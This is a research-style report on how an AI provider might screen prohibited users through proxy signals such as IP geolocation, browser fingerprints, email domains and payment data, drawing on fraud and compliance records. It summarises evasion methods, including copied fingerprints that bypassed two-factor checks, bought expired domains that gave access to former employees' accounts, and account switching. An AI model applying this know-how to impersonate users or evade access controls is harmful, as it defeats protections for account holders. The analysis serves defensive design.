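The threshold for risky payments, *m* / (*m* + *ℓ*), is a special case of a rule that compares the expected costs of any two errors. In the general rule, *C*<sub>FP</sub>, the cost of refusing a permitted user (a false positive), replaces the lost profit, and *C*<sub>FN</sub>, the cost of admitting a prohibited one (a false negative), replaces the loss from abuse. If correct decisions cost nothing, as Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show, the provider should refuse an applicant whose probability *p* of being prohibited satisfies

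*p* ≥ *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

Refusing someone who is probably innocent can be rational. In Elkan's card example, a bank loses $20 by refusing a legitimate payment and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. It earns 2% on a legitimate payment that it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%. If its flags are right 32% of the time, it should refuse flagged payments of that size even though most of them are legitimate.

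The rule can even justify acting on flags that are right 0.095% of the time. Suppose that wrongly refusing an account costs the AI provider $20. The policy with the lowest expected cost then depends on the average harm from one admitted prohibited user:

| Cheapest policy | Average harm if detection is 95% | Average harm if detection is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | Below $21,000 | Below $100,000 |
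| Refuse flagged accounts | $21,000 to $40 million | $100,000 to $2.5 million |
| Refuse everyone | Above $40 million | Above $2.5 million |

The signals affect the decision only in the middle row, and adaptation narrows that row from both ends. Above it, even an unflagged account is too risky, so the provider must withhold the capability or demand stronger evidence from every applicant. Ling and Sheng mention a bomb on a plane, where missing it does far more harm than searching an innocent passenger. Airports can search everyone because a search does much less harm than refusing to let someone fly.

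A provider cannot tell which row applies to it because it has no record from which to estimate *C*<sub>FN</sub>. The $20 figure is also doubtful because it covers the provider's lost profit but not the customer's loss, which could be large if, say, a hospital's security team cannot get a tool it needs.

### When four signals count as one

A provider seldom relies on one signal, and combining several looks like a way out of the base-rate problem. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says that a signal multiplies the odds that an applicant is permitted by

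P(signal | permitted) / P(signal | prohibited)

Suppose every permitted user has a local home IP address, a local card, an old email account and an ordinary device fingerprint, while one in ten prohibited users has any given one of them. Each signal then multiplies the odds that a user is permitted by 10. If prohibited users acquire the signals independently, only one in 10,000 has all four, so together the signals multiply the odds by 10,000. Among 100 prohibited users, there is about a 1% chance that at least one has all four.

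Now suppose that one supplier provides all four signals together, so a prohibited user has either all of them or none. One in ten still has each signal, but they are the same users, so ten of the 100 pass. The four signals together multiply the odds by 10, as one would alone. In an intermediate case, 80% of the prohibited users who have the first signal also have the second, 80% of those have the third, and 80% of those have the fourth. The four signals then multiply the odds by about 20.

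A provider that tested the signals one at a time would find a factor of 10 for each and not notice the difference. Elkan warns about this error in *naive Bayes* classifiers, which treat signals as independent within each class. The probabilities they produce tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although they often rank cases in the right order. He recommends finding the best threshold by experiment, which is hard for a provider with very few confirmed prohibited users.

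Some systems discount repeated evidence by design. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe a score that the security company CrowdStrike uses to look for abuse of its own products. Within each source of data, *t* warning signs of the same grade contribute

*W*(1 − *e*<sup>−*αt*</sup>)

where *W* is the most that the grade can add and *α* sets how quickly the contribution levels off. The first sign counts most and each further one counts less. This limits double counting, but the formula applies the same discount whether the signs are truly independent or come from one supplier.

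The same caution applies to step-up checks. If the provider puts its 100,094 flagged accounts through a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, about 90 prohibited users and 1,000 permitted ones remain flagged. The share of correct flags rises from 0.095% to about 8%. If the second test only consults the same IP database again, the same accounts stay flagged and the share stays at 0.095%. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different screening methods in sequence, but it found no serious studies of doing so with employees.

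Checking only the highest scorers can also waste effort. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes a mathematical argument that screening people at least in proportion to their prior probability of being a terrorist is no more efficient than random sampling, because the same innocent people are screened repeatedly. A provider can avoid some of these repeat checks by recording who has already passed.

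### One person with many accounts

The figures above assume that each person applies once. If a refused applicant can return with new details, and the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, she will more likely than not get in within fourteen attempts. The provider could stop her if it knew that the fourteen applicants were one person. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that knowing this is practically impossible in a large system without a trusted authority.

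Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or do work for one another. Such networks often give the same task to several machines in case some are hostile, but this gives no protection if one hostile machine is posing as all of them. He distinguishes *entities*, the real participants, from *identities*, the names they appear under. In a *Sybil attack*, one entity forges several identities.

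In his model, participants know one another only through messages on a shared network. The model is otherwise kind to the defenders, since every message arrives and everyone can use cryptography. A participant can test a newcomer by demanding work, such as the solution to a computational puzzle, or can accept newcomers for whom known identities vouch. Douceur proves four limits:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can present at least ten identities.
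- If newcomers do not all take the test at the same time, one attacker can present any number of identities, because it can reuse its resources for each.
- If *q* vouchers are enough for admission, *q* attackers working together can vouch for any number of false identities. Fewer can do it if they have enough resources.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present several identities. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, it can present 20.

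To prevent the attack, participants would need to have nearly equal resources, test every identity at the same time, and require more vouchers for each identity than there are faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

An AI provider is a central operator, but it relies on others, such as banks and telecoms companies, to establish which applicants are the same person. Douceur notes that systems which identify machines by IP address rely in the same way on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of addresses, and that a seemingly unrelated change to addressing can undermine them. A fee is a better test than a puzzle in one respect, because money spent on one account cannot be spent on the next. But an attacker with a larger budget can buy proportionally more accounts, and at $5 each, $10,000 buys 2,000.

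There are two main replies to Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack, but objects that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. *On the establishment of distinct identities in overlay networks* proposes protocols that need no central authority that knows the participants. They use geometry to locate participants and issue certificates that can show that two identities are distinct, even if some of the certifiers are corrupt. Douceur's result doesn't apply to these protocols because they use physical information that his model leaves out. They are less useful to a provider, because one organisation can have machines in many places.

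Even a complete solution would establish only that two accounts belong to different people, and both of those people might be prohibited.

### When faking pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models what happens when people know how a classifier judges them. Its opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy large numbers of books and leave them unread.

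In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. A player called Contestant, whose true features are *x*, may present different features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Jury wants to judge the original features correctly, while Contestant wants to maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted rather than refused, so he fakes his features only if some acceptable set costs him less than 2. More generally, a signal is reliable only while faking it costs more than the faker would gain. A signal that costs $50 to fake will stop a fraudster who hopes to make $30, but the provider learns very little from it about an organisation that values access at $50,000.

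Jury can do well if costs are *separable*, which means that each set of features has a price of its own and Contestant pays only the difference:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)}

The best classifier then accepts everyone whose history would cost more than a certain amount to build. Suppose a permitted user's history would cost $100, a prohibited user's would cost $20, and access is worth $50 to either. A threshold of $80 works, because a prohibited user would have to spend $60 to gain $50. If access is worth $50,000 to prohibited users, the threshold must be at least $50,020. A permitted user who values access at $2,000 will not spend $49,920 to reach that threshold, so no threshold separates the two groups.

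Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated roughly what a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features, then simulated the changes. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimates were inaccurate. Because the spammers' responses were calculated, the experiment provides little evidence of how real spammers would behave.

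How hard each signal is to change matters more for access control. A spammer can easily change the length of a message, but removing its malware link defeats the purpose of sending the message. IP addresses and email domains are more like message length, since a prohibited user can change either and still use the model as planned.

Later work relaxes the model's assumptions:

- *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lets people value the outcome differently, as a fraudster and an intelligence service would. It calls separable costs a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement".
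- In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the classifier's owner does not know what faking costs each person and learns over many rounds. A provider that rarely discovers its mistakes would have little to learn from.
- *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier harder to game also widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups must spend to satisfy it.

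Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs are not separable, even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve. Finding one is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems. These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be easier for a real sign-up page.

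### What imperfect signals still achieve

Proxy signals can still be useful. If a provider raises the cost of a convincing false account from nothing to $50, it stops everyone who stands to gain less than $50. The signal is weakest against those who remain, who have more to gain, but there may be far fewer of them.

False accounts also leave traces. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a safeguard that tracks each user across sessions. The safeguard works only if the user keeps a stable identifier, such as an account. Users could evade it by switching accounts, but according to the study, new accounts and payment methods take money and effort, and the switching itself may look abnormal.

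CrowdStrike's results show that a search for rare abuse can be practical. Drew and colleagues report that over five months, 23 of the 173 alerts that investigators reviewed from the new system were correct (13%), compared with 71 of 1,925 from the older rules (3.7%). Of 28 known past cases, the new system caught 39% and the older rules caught 4%. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had tuned the system's score on the same cases. The system could also use what people did inside the product and whether investigators already had a case open, neither of which a provider can know about a new customer at sign-up.

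A test can deter people even when it is poor at detecting them. The National Research Council thought that polygraph tests probably discouraged some security violations and prompted admissions, because people believed they worked. It advised agencies that used the tests to treat a failed one only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that overconfidence in the tests could lead agencies to relax other precautions, and that well-resourced adversaries were the most likely to use countermeasures effectively.

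### The missing numbers

Theory shows how what an indirect signal can prove depends on its error rates, the base rate and how hard the signal is to fake, but it does not supply those values. Different values can change the result a lot. If there were 10,000 prohibited users among the 10 million accounts instead of 100, nearly 9% of the flags would be correct.

Payment companies can estimate their fraud rates from disputed payments, and researchers have collected the prices of fake accounts. The detection rate for prohibited users is harder to measure, because a provider cannot count the ones it misses.

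## Measurement studies of how well each signal identifies a user

To measure how accurate a signal is, researchers need the correct answer from another source, such as the GPS position of a school or a cookie showing that the same browser has come back. Many studies have done this for IP addresses and browser fingerprints, but there is much less evidence about email domains and payment cards.

### Locating an IP address

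*IP Geolocation Databases* (Poese, Kaafar and colleagues, 2011) compared three databases with the internal routing data of a large European internet provider, which showed where the provider used each of 357 blocks of addresses. The databases gave the right country for 96–98% of the blocks but were poor at finding the city. Where a database listed exactly the same block as the provider, two of the databases came within a few tens of kilometres less than 20% of the time, and the third was wrong by 200 to 800 kilometres, in a country only about 800 kilometres across. One database company had split the blocks into pieces of as few as eight addresses to be more precise, but this made its results worse because many of the pieces had wrong locations.

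Databases did less well on routers, the machines that forward traffic between networks. In *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases*, Gharaibeh, Shah and colleagues (2017) tested four databases on 16,586 router addresses. They located some routers from place codes in their names, such as airport codes. Others replied to a measuring device in half a millisecond or less, so they were within 50 kilometres of it. The best database gave the right country for 89.4% of the addresses and the other three for about 78%, although database companies usually report more than 97%.

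The errors also overlapped. Three of the databases, two of them from the same company, gave the same wrong location for 2,277 addresses, which made up more than 60% of each one's errors. Gharaibeh and colleagues suspected registry data was one cause. Of 2,793 routers outside the United States with addresses from the North American registry, one database placed 70% in the United States. A provider that consults several databases may therefore get the same registry entry several times and mistake it for confirmation.

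Both tests are now old, and results for routers may not apply to customers. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much larger test of ordinary connections, using 37,302 pairs of an IP address and a known location in 175 countries. About 16,000 pairs came from RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices whose hosts report where they are. The rest came from internet speed tests at 4,872 schools with recorded GPS positions, mostly in poorer countries. The researchers looked up every address in four databases.

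| Measure | Range across the four databases |
|---|---:|
| Median error, fixed networks | 3–16 km |
| Median error, mobile networks | 179–207 km |
| More than 100 km off, Americas | 8–22% |
| More than 100 km off, Europe | 9–20% |
| More than 100 km off, Oceania | 43–46% |
| More than 100 km off, Asia | 53–61% |
| More than 100 km off, Africa | 66–72% |
| Wrong country | under 1% |

Geolocation databases assign one location to a whole range of IP addresses, and about 70% of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 kilometres apart. The paid version of one product was only slightly more accurate than the free version, with a median error of 17 kilometres instead of 19, and both had a median error of 186 kilometres on mobile networks. MaxMind publishes an "accuracy radius" with each location, but 51% of the true locations were outside it, and a tenth were at least ten times the radius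 away.

The last row is somewhat reassuring for a provider that only needs to know a customer's country, but an error rate of 1% would put 100,000 of 10 million customers in the wrong country, a thousand times the number of prohibited users in the earlier example. The errors also cluster. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, so a provider relying on either could misjudge many of one operator's customers at once. For phones, the databases are not precise enough to apply a rule that follows a border inside a country, such as a state law.

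An accuracy figure also leaves out the addresses for which a database has no location. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) looked up 52,784 router addresses. Three databases had a location for more than 92% of them, but MaxMind had one for only 46%. A provider has to decide what to do with users whose addresses have no listed location, and if it admits or refuses them all, it does so without knowing where they are.

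### Many users behind one address

Many people may share an IP address, even one whose location is known exactly. The older and still common form of IP address allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many carriers therefore put their subscribers behind shared public addresses, which is called *carrier-grade NAT* (network address translation). Subscribers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

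In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described how Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other websites, tries to recognise such addresses. They write that one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. No label in a web request marks a shared address, so they first had to assemble examples:

- They traced the path of traffic from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices, looking for the extra translation step that carriers insert.
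- They searched the technical names of addresses for abbreviations such as "cgnat".
- They took relay addresses from public lists and from relay services to which they subscribed.

This gave them more than 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 relay addresses and almost 900,000 with a single subscriber. They trained a model on 70% of these examples, using features such as the variety of software behind an address, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly. The labels were themselves inferred, so this figure measures how well the model reproduces the labels. Most of its errors were relays that it mistook for carrier-shared addresses, usually where ordinary broadband customers had neighbouring addresses.

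Cloudflare's customers limited the traffic of carrier-shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses. Yet the median share of requests that looked automated was almost the same for shared addresses (4.8%) and others (4.7%), and the mean was lower for shared ones (7% against 13.1%). Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many people's legitimate requests from one address add up and exceed the limit. This mostly affects poorer regions, because North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. African carriers share addresses more than others and also put more users behind each one.

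One user can also have many addresses. In the test by Nabi and colleagues, the 4,872 schools appeared under an average of more than four addresses each within a month. A provider that bans an address may therefore block hundreds of other people and still fail to recognise the person it meant to ban when they return under a different address.

### How many bits single out a person

A browser fingerprint can distinguish people who share an address if it is rare enough. Each bit of rarity, or *surprisal*, halves the number of candidates, so about 33 bits are enough to identify one person among 8 billion.

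The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, calculates how many bits of identifying information ordinary facts provide. A birthday provides 8.51 bits, because about one person in 365 has it. The postcode 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, provides 23.81 bits, because 452 of the world's 6.6 billion people lived there in 2007. Together the two provide 32.32 bits, and on average 1.2 of the 452 residents would share a given birthday. Gender adds one more bit and usually leaves one person.

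A study of fingerprints needs the average over all browsers, which is called *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of browsers with fingerprint *i*. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) reported the first large measurement. Eckersley collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers in under three weeks through Panopticlick, a website that showed visitors how recognisable they were. Of these browsers, 83.6% had a fingerprint that was unique in the sample. Among browsers with the Flash or Java add-ons, which revealed the installed fonts, the figure was 94.2%.

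The browser fingerprints had at least 18.1 bits of entropy, so a typical fingerprint would recur in about one browser in 287,000. Among 8 billion browsers, about 28,000 would share it. The true entropy may have been higher, because the entropy measured in a sample of 470,161 browsers cannot exceed 18.8 bits, even if every fingerprint is unique.

Jonathan Mayer's thesis, which preceded Eckersley's study, argued that nobody could tell whether a fingerprint that is unique in a sample is also unique in the world. If a fingerprint appears once among 470,161 browsers, the best single estimate of its frequency is one in 470,161, which would mean about 17,000 copies among 8 billion browsers. Eckersley replied that the 392,938 unique fingerprints cannot all be that common, because it would then be extraordinarily unlikely for every one of them to appear exactly once, so many must be much rarer. He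 did not estimate a worldwide figure, because his visitors were so technically educated and concerned about privacy that extrapolating from them would mean little.

### Why fewer browsers looked unique in 2018

*Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) studied a more typical group of web users. A script on the weather and political news pages of one of France's 15 most popular websites collected over two million fingerprints in six months. Only 33.6% were unique. The table compares these results with those from Panopticlick and from AmIUnique, a similar test site for volunteers. The last four rows give the entropy of individual properties.

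| | Panopticlick, 2010 | AmIUnique, 2014–15 | French website, 2016–17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fingerprints | 470,161 | 118,934 | 2,067,942 |
| Unique | 83.6% | 89.4% | 33.6% |
| List of plug-ins | 15.4 bits | 11.1 bits | 9.5 bits |
| Browser and system version | 10.0 bits | 9.8 bits | 7.2 bits |
| Screen | 4.8 bits | 4.9 bits | 4.8 bits |
| Time zone | 3.0 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.2 bits |

The audience accounts for much of the difference. People who visit a website about fingerprinting tend to have unusual machines. Linux ran on 16.9% of the desktop computers that visited AmIUnique, but on only 0.9% of those that visited the French site. Almost all the French site's visitors also shared a time zone and language, so these properties hardly distinguished them.

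Sample size also affects the share of fingerprints that are unique, because a browser is more likely to match another among two million than among a hundred thousand. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew samples as small as AmIUnique's from their own data, the unique share rose from 35.7% to 56% for desktop computers and from 18.5% to 29% for phones. AmIUnique had found about 90% and 81%, so sample size explains only part of the difference.

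Browser makers were also abandoning plug-ins, whose names and version numbers had been the most revealing property. When the researchers treated all plug-in lists on desktop computers as identical, the share of those computers with a unique fingerprint fell from 35.7% to 16.5%.

*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* collected data in December 2023 from 8,400 paid participants in the United States. The user-agent string, which names the browser and operating system, had an entropy of 4.6 bits, less than half of Eckersley's figure. Browser makers had by then cut the detail in that string, and Chromium browsers had started returning the same plug-in list for everyone. The study also found that fingerprinting singled out older and lower-income people more easily, so a provider that relies on it does not recognise all its customers equally well.

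Fingerprints are least able to separate users on mobile networks, where shared addresses are common. In the French data, 59% of mobile fingerprints belonged to groups of more than 50 identical ones, compared with about 8% on desktop computers. The largest mobile group had 13,241 members, about 5% of all the phones. If a carrier put a thousand of these phones behind one address, around 53 of them would share that fingerprint.

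### How long a fingerprint lasts

A fingerprint is of little use for recognizing a returning user if it changes between visits. Researchers can measure how often this happens by leaving a cookie in the browser and comparing the fingerprints from two visits. Eckersley did this with 8,833 users who returned to Panopticlick after more than a day, and 37.4% had changed fingerprints at least once. He thought this overstated the normal rate, because the site encouraged people to experiment with their settings. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* cites a later study by Vastel and colleagues (2018), which used AmIUnique volunteers who had installed a browser extension for the purpose. In that study, half of the browsers changed their fingerprint in less than five days and 80% in less than ten.

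Most fingerprint changes have ordinary causes, such as a browser update, a new font or an external monitor, and services can often link the new fingerprint to the old one. Eckersley wrote a simple program that looked for an earlier fingerprint differing in only one of eight properties. It found the right predecessor for 65% of the changed fingerprints, chose a wrong one for 0.56% and made no guess for the rest. He left out browsers without Flash or Java, and current browsers have neither, so these figures can't be assumed to hold today.

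Changing one property can also make a common browser fingerprint unique. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints that more than 50 browsers shared and replaced one property, such as the language or the list of fonts, with another plausible value. On desktop computers, more than 85% of the altered fingerprints were unique. Someone who adds Spanish to a French browser may therefore become easier to recognise.

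Together, these studies do not give a provider a reliable recognition rate for its own users. *SoK* notes that findings on uniqueness vary with dataset size, and that it is unclear whether they apply to other devices, other populations or real browsing conditions.

### Copies and AI agents

A website cannot inspect a device directly, so it relies on what the browser reports, which may be false. Careless changes to these reports are easy to spot. Eckersley found 378 browsers that reported being iPhones but had Flash, which iPhones did not support, and 72 that reported being Firefox but had an Internet Explorer storage feature. Changing one property made these browsers more conspicuous because it no longer matched the others.

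A complete copy of a browser fingerprint has no internal contradictions to reveal that it is fake. *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (Lin, Ilia and colleagues, 2022) reproduced users' fingerprints on different devices and deceived the login checks of high-value web services. In some cases this bypassed two-factor authentication, because the services skipped the stronger check when the fingerprint matched. A match therefore shows that a browser gave the answers normally expected from a familiar device, which an impostor's browser can also give.

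Newer methods try to measure the hardware instead of asking the browser about it. Guri and Fibert (2025), in *Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly*, had browsers run processor, memory and input-output tasks at close to the machine's full speed and built a fingerprint from how the tasks ran. They report that this significantly improves identification accuracy. If so, it would help a provider recognise a machine, but not the person using it.

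AI agents now browse websites and fill in forms for their users. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared the fingerprints of seven such agents with those of human participants. Three, including Anthropic's Claude, shared browser fingerprints. The other four, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, each had a distinctive fingerprint, resulting either from the remote machines on which some agents run or from deliberate changes to the properties that the browser reports. One agent, Skyvern, appeared to override parts of its fingerprint.

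A fingerprint may therefore show a provider which agent is visiting but not which user it is acting for. If an agent runs on its maker's servers, the fingerprint reflects the time zone, fonts and graphics hardware of those servers, so two customers on different continents can look like the same device. A service that links accounts by device would then link unrelated people who use the same agent.

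### Email domains that outlive their companies

An email address at a company's domain is supposed to show a connection with the company, but an outsider can gain control of the address by buying the domain after the company fails. Dylan Ayrey, of the security firm Truffle Security, showed this in January 2025 in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*. He bought the domain of one failed startup and could then log in to former employees' old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several personnel systems, some of which held tax documents and social security numbers. He could not access the employees' old emails.

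When someone uses "Sign in with Google", Google sends the service the user's email address and the organisation's domain. Both stay the same when the domain changes hands, so a service that relies on them cannot distinguish the new owner from the former staff. Google also sends a code for each user that should stay constant, and checking it could have exposed the change of owner. But services had a reason to ignore it. A staff engineer at a large technology company told Ayrey that the code changed in about 0.04% of logins, so requiring it to match would lock out hundreds of the company's legitimate users each week.

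Ayrey used a database of startups to find more than 100,000 failed companies' domains that were for sale. He extrapolated from this to estimate that more than 10 million accounts were exposed, assuming ten employees per company and ten services per employee. He did not test how many of the domains would have given access to any accounts. Google closed his report without a fix in October 2024, then reopened it in December, paid him a $1,337 reward and said it was working on a fix.

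His test covered a single domain, so it does not give a rate, but it refutes the assumption that control of a domain proves current membership of an organisation. The false signal could also have been convincing, because an AI provider would have seen an established account, an organisation's domain and a successful sign-in through Google, all of which normally count in a customer's favour. The organisation no longer existed, so the provider could not have asked it who its employees were.

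Ordinary cases, such as a contractor who keeps a mailbox after a project ends, are probably far more common. To measure them, a researcher would have to compare a company's active mailboxes with its current staff list, and companies have little reason to publish either.

### Cardholders and users

There is little public evidence on how often the cardholder and the user of an online account are different people. To measure this directly, researchers would need a sample of accounts for which they had verified the identities of both.

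Disputed payments are a poor substitute because they reveal a mismatch between cardholder and user only when the cardholder objects. A manager whose team shares one card or a parent who pays for a student's account has no reason to object, and a reseller who pays for a hundred customers' accounts has a strong reason not to. Fraud figures therefore mainly cover stolen cards and leave out cases where someone willingly pays for another person's account. Those cases may matter more for access decisions, because a prohibited user with a cooperative cardholder produces a valid payment and no complaint.

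### People who choose their signals

The studies of addresses and fingerprints have limited use for access control because nearly everyone in the samples had ordinary reasons for the signals they sent. The schools in the test by Nabi and colleagues, for example, were not trying to appear in another country. The researchers also removed every address that appeared at more than one school or measuring device, because it probably belonged to a relay or a carrier's shared pool and so had no single true location to test against. The error rate of under 1% therefore applies only to connections without an obvious relay.

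A better database would not close this gap, because it would still return the relay's country.

The fingerprint samples have a similar gap. Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected data only from visitors who accepted cookies, which excludes some of the people most determined to avoid recognition. Panopticlick came closer to testing people who choose their signals, because its visitors could see their results and try to change them, though this also makes it a poor guide to ordinary browsers. Even these visitors were mostly curious and had nothing to gain by looking like someone else.

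These studies help a provider estimate *f* in Bayes' rule, the share of permitted users the provider would wrongly flag. If a provider refuses connections from certain countries, for example, a low rate of wrong-country errors means it would mistakenly refuse few customers elsewhere. The studies do not estimate *d*, the share of prohibited users the provider would catch, because that depends on what those users do once they know which signals the provider checks.

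## Records from payments, tax and sanctions compliance, where proxies are good enough

Some official rules accept proxy signals even though regulators know people can fake them. EU payment law lets banks skip a stronger check when the signals look ordinary. EU tax law lets a seller use a billing address and an IP address to work out which country should receive the tax on a download. The US Treasury has penalised companies that held IP data and did not act on it. These rules can work without a good estimate of how many evaders they miss, because their goal is a tolerable rate of loss or a reasonable effort.

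### Fraud on European payments

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from banks and payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraudulent payments at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023 but still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Cards have a higher rate, especially when the buyer pays remotely:

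| Card payments in 2024 | Fraud as a share of value | Fraud as a share of the number of payments |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.033% | 0.015% |
| In person | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| Remote | 0.091% | 0.068% |

About €91 of every €100,000 in remote card payments was fraudulent. Of 111 billion card payments, 17 million were fraudulent, and these averaged €76.

These rates count frauds that succeeded after providers had screened the payments. Attempted fraud must be more common, so these rates are not the base rates that Bayes' rule calls for.

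### When a risk score can replace a stronger check

EU law generally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only she knows (such as a password), something only she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For online card payments, this usually means a 3-D Secure challenge.

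Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider may skip strong customer authentication for a remote payment of up to €500 if it analyses the payment and finds the risk low, and if its own fraud rate is low enough. Among other things, it must find no abnormal spending, no unusual information about the payer's device or software, and no abnormal location. The provider mostly compares the payment with the payer's earlier ones, so it does not need to learn anything new about the payer's identity.

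The highest permitted fraud rate depends on the size of the payment:

| Payment of up to | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
|---|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate each quarter by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments of one type by the value of all its remote payments of that type, including those with strong authentication. Fraud counts even if the provider recovered the money. If the rate stays above a ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that band.

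Suppose a provider handles €200 million in remote card payments in a quarter, of which €160,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.08%, so it may skip strong authentication for low-risk payments of up to €100. It would have to cut fraud to €120,000 to raise that limit to €250, and to €20,000 to raise it to €500.

The ceilings fall as payments get larger, which keeps the expected loss small. At the ceiling rate, the expected loss is 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The provider also has a reason to be careful because it is liable for unauthorised payments when it uses an exemption, as the EBA and ECB explain.

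In 2024, providers relied on risk analysis for 29% of the remote card payments that went through without strong authentication. The fraud rates differed considerably by the reason for skipping it:

| Reason for no strong authentication | Fraud rate, first half of 2024 | Fraud rate, second half of 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Low risk according to risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
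| Small amount | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.15% | 0.12% |

Payments that providers had judged low-risk had a fraud rate only slightly below that of payments exempted for being small, and close to the 0.091% rate for all remote card payments. The analysis may still be useful, since the same payments might have had much more fraud if providers had waived the check without it. But "low-risk" here evidently means that the provider can afford the fraud losses.

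Payments to trusted payees did much better. A payer must pass strong authentication to add a payee to the list, so the provider has a stronger check to rely on, although people probably also choose safe payees.

The EBA (2025) reports that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong authentication, or trick legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments. Theory predicts this adaptation, but the ceilings on fraud rates limit it. If fraudsters learn to pass one provider's risk analysis, its measured fraud rate rises above the ceiling and it loses the exemption.

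### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the ceilings above still apply. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), a payments practitioner's blog post, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The text was not yet law because Parliament still had to hold its second reading. Its measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian newswire report.

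The new rules rely more on monitoring. PwC Legal (2026) lists among the largest changes mandatory transaction monitoring on both the payer's and payee's sides and a right to a refund for customers deceived by someone impersonating their payment provider. The current ceilings are set in a technical standard, which regulators can revise separately from the main law.

The refund right addresses a large gap. In 2024, customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to fraudulent credit transfers, compared with 38% of card losses. In most credit transfer fraud by value, a fraudster manipulated the payer into sending the money. In these cases, the account holder was using their own phone and could pass every authentication check. The EBA and ECB acknowledge that authenticating a payment does not automatically show that the payer validly consented to it.

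Card customers do not always get their money back either, and their share of losses ranged from about 12% to more than 87%, depending on the country. A low overall fraud rate can therefore be acceptable to a payment company, which can spread its losses over thousands of payments, and still leave some of its customers with a loss they cannot spread in this way.

### Locating a buyer for VAT

Value added tax (VAT) on digital services sold to consumers in the EU generally goes to the country where the buyer lives, at that country's rate. A company that sells a €10 subscription cannot reasonably ask every buyer for proof of residence. The implementing regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) instead requires sellers to check the buyer's information through "normal commercial security measures", such as identity or payment checks.

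In the ordinary online case, the law presumes that the buyer lives in the country that the seller identifies from two pieces of evidence that do not contradict each other. The regulation lists:

- the billing address
- the IP address or another form of geolocation
- bank details, such as the location of the account or the billing address that the bank holds
- the country code on the SIM card
- the location of a fixed landline through which the buyer receives the service
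- other commercially relevant information.

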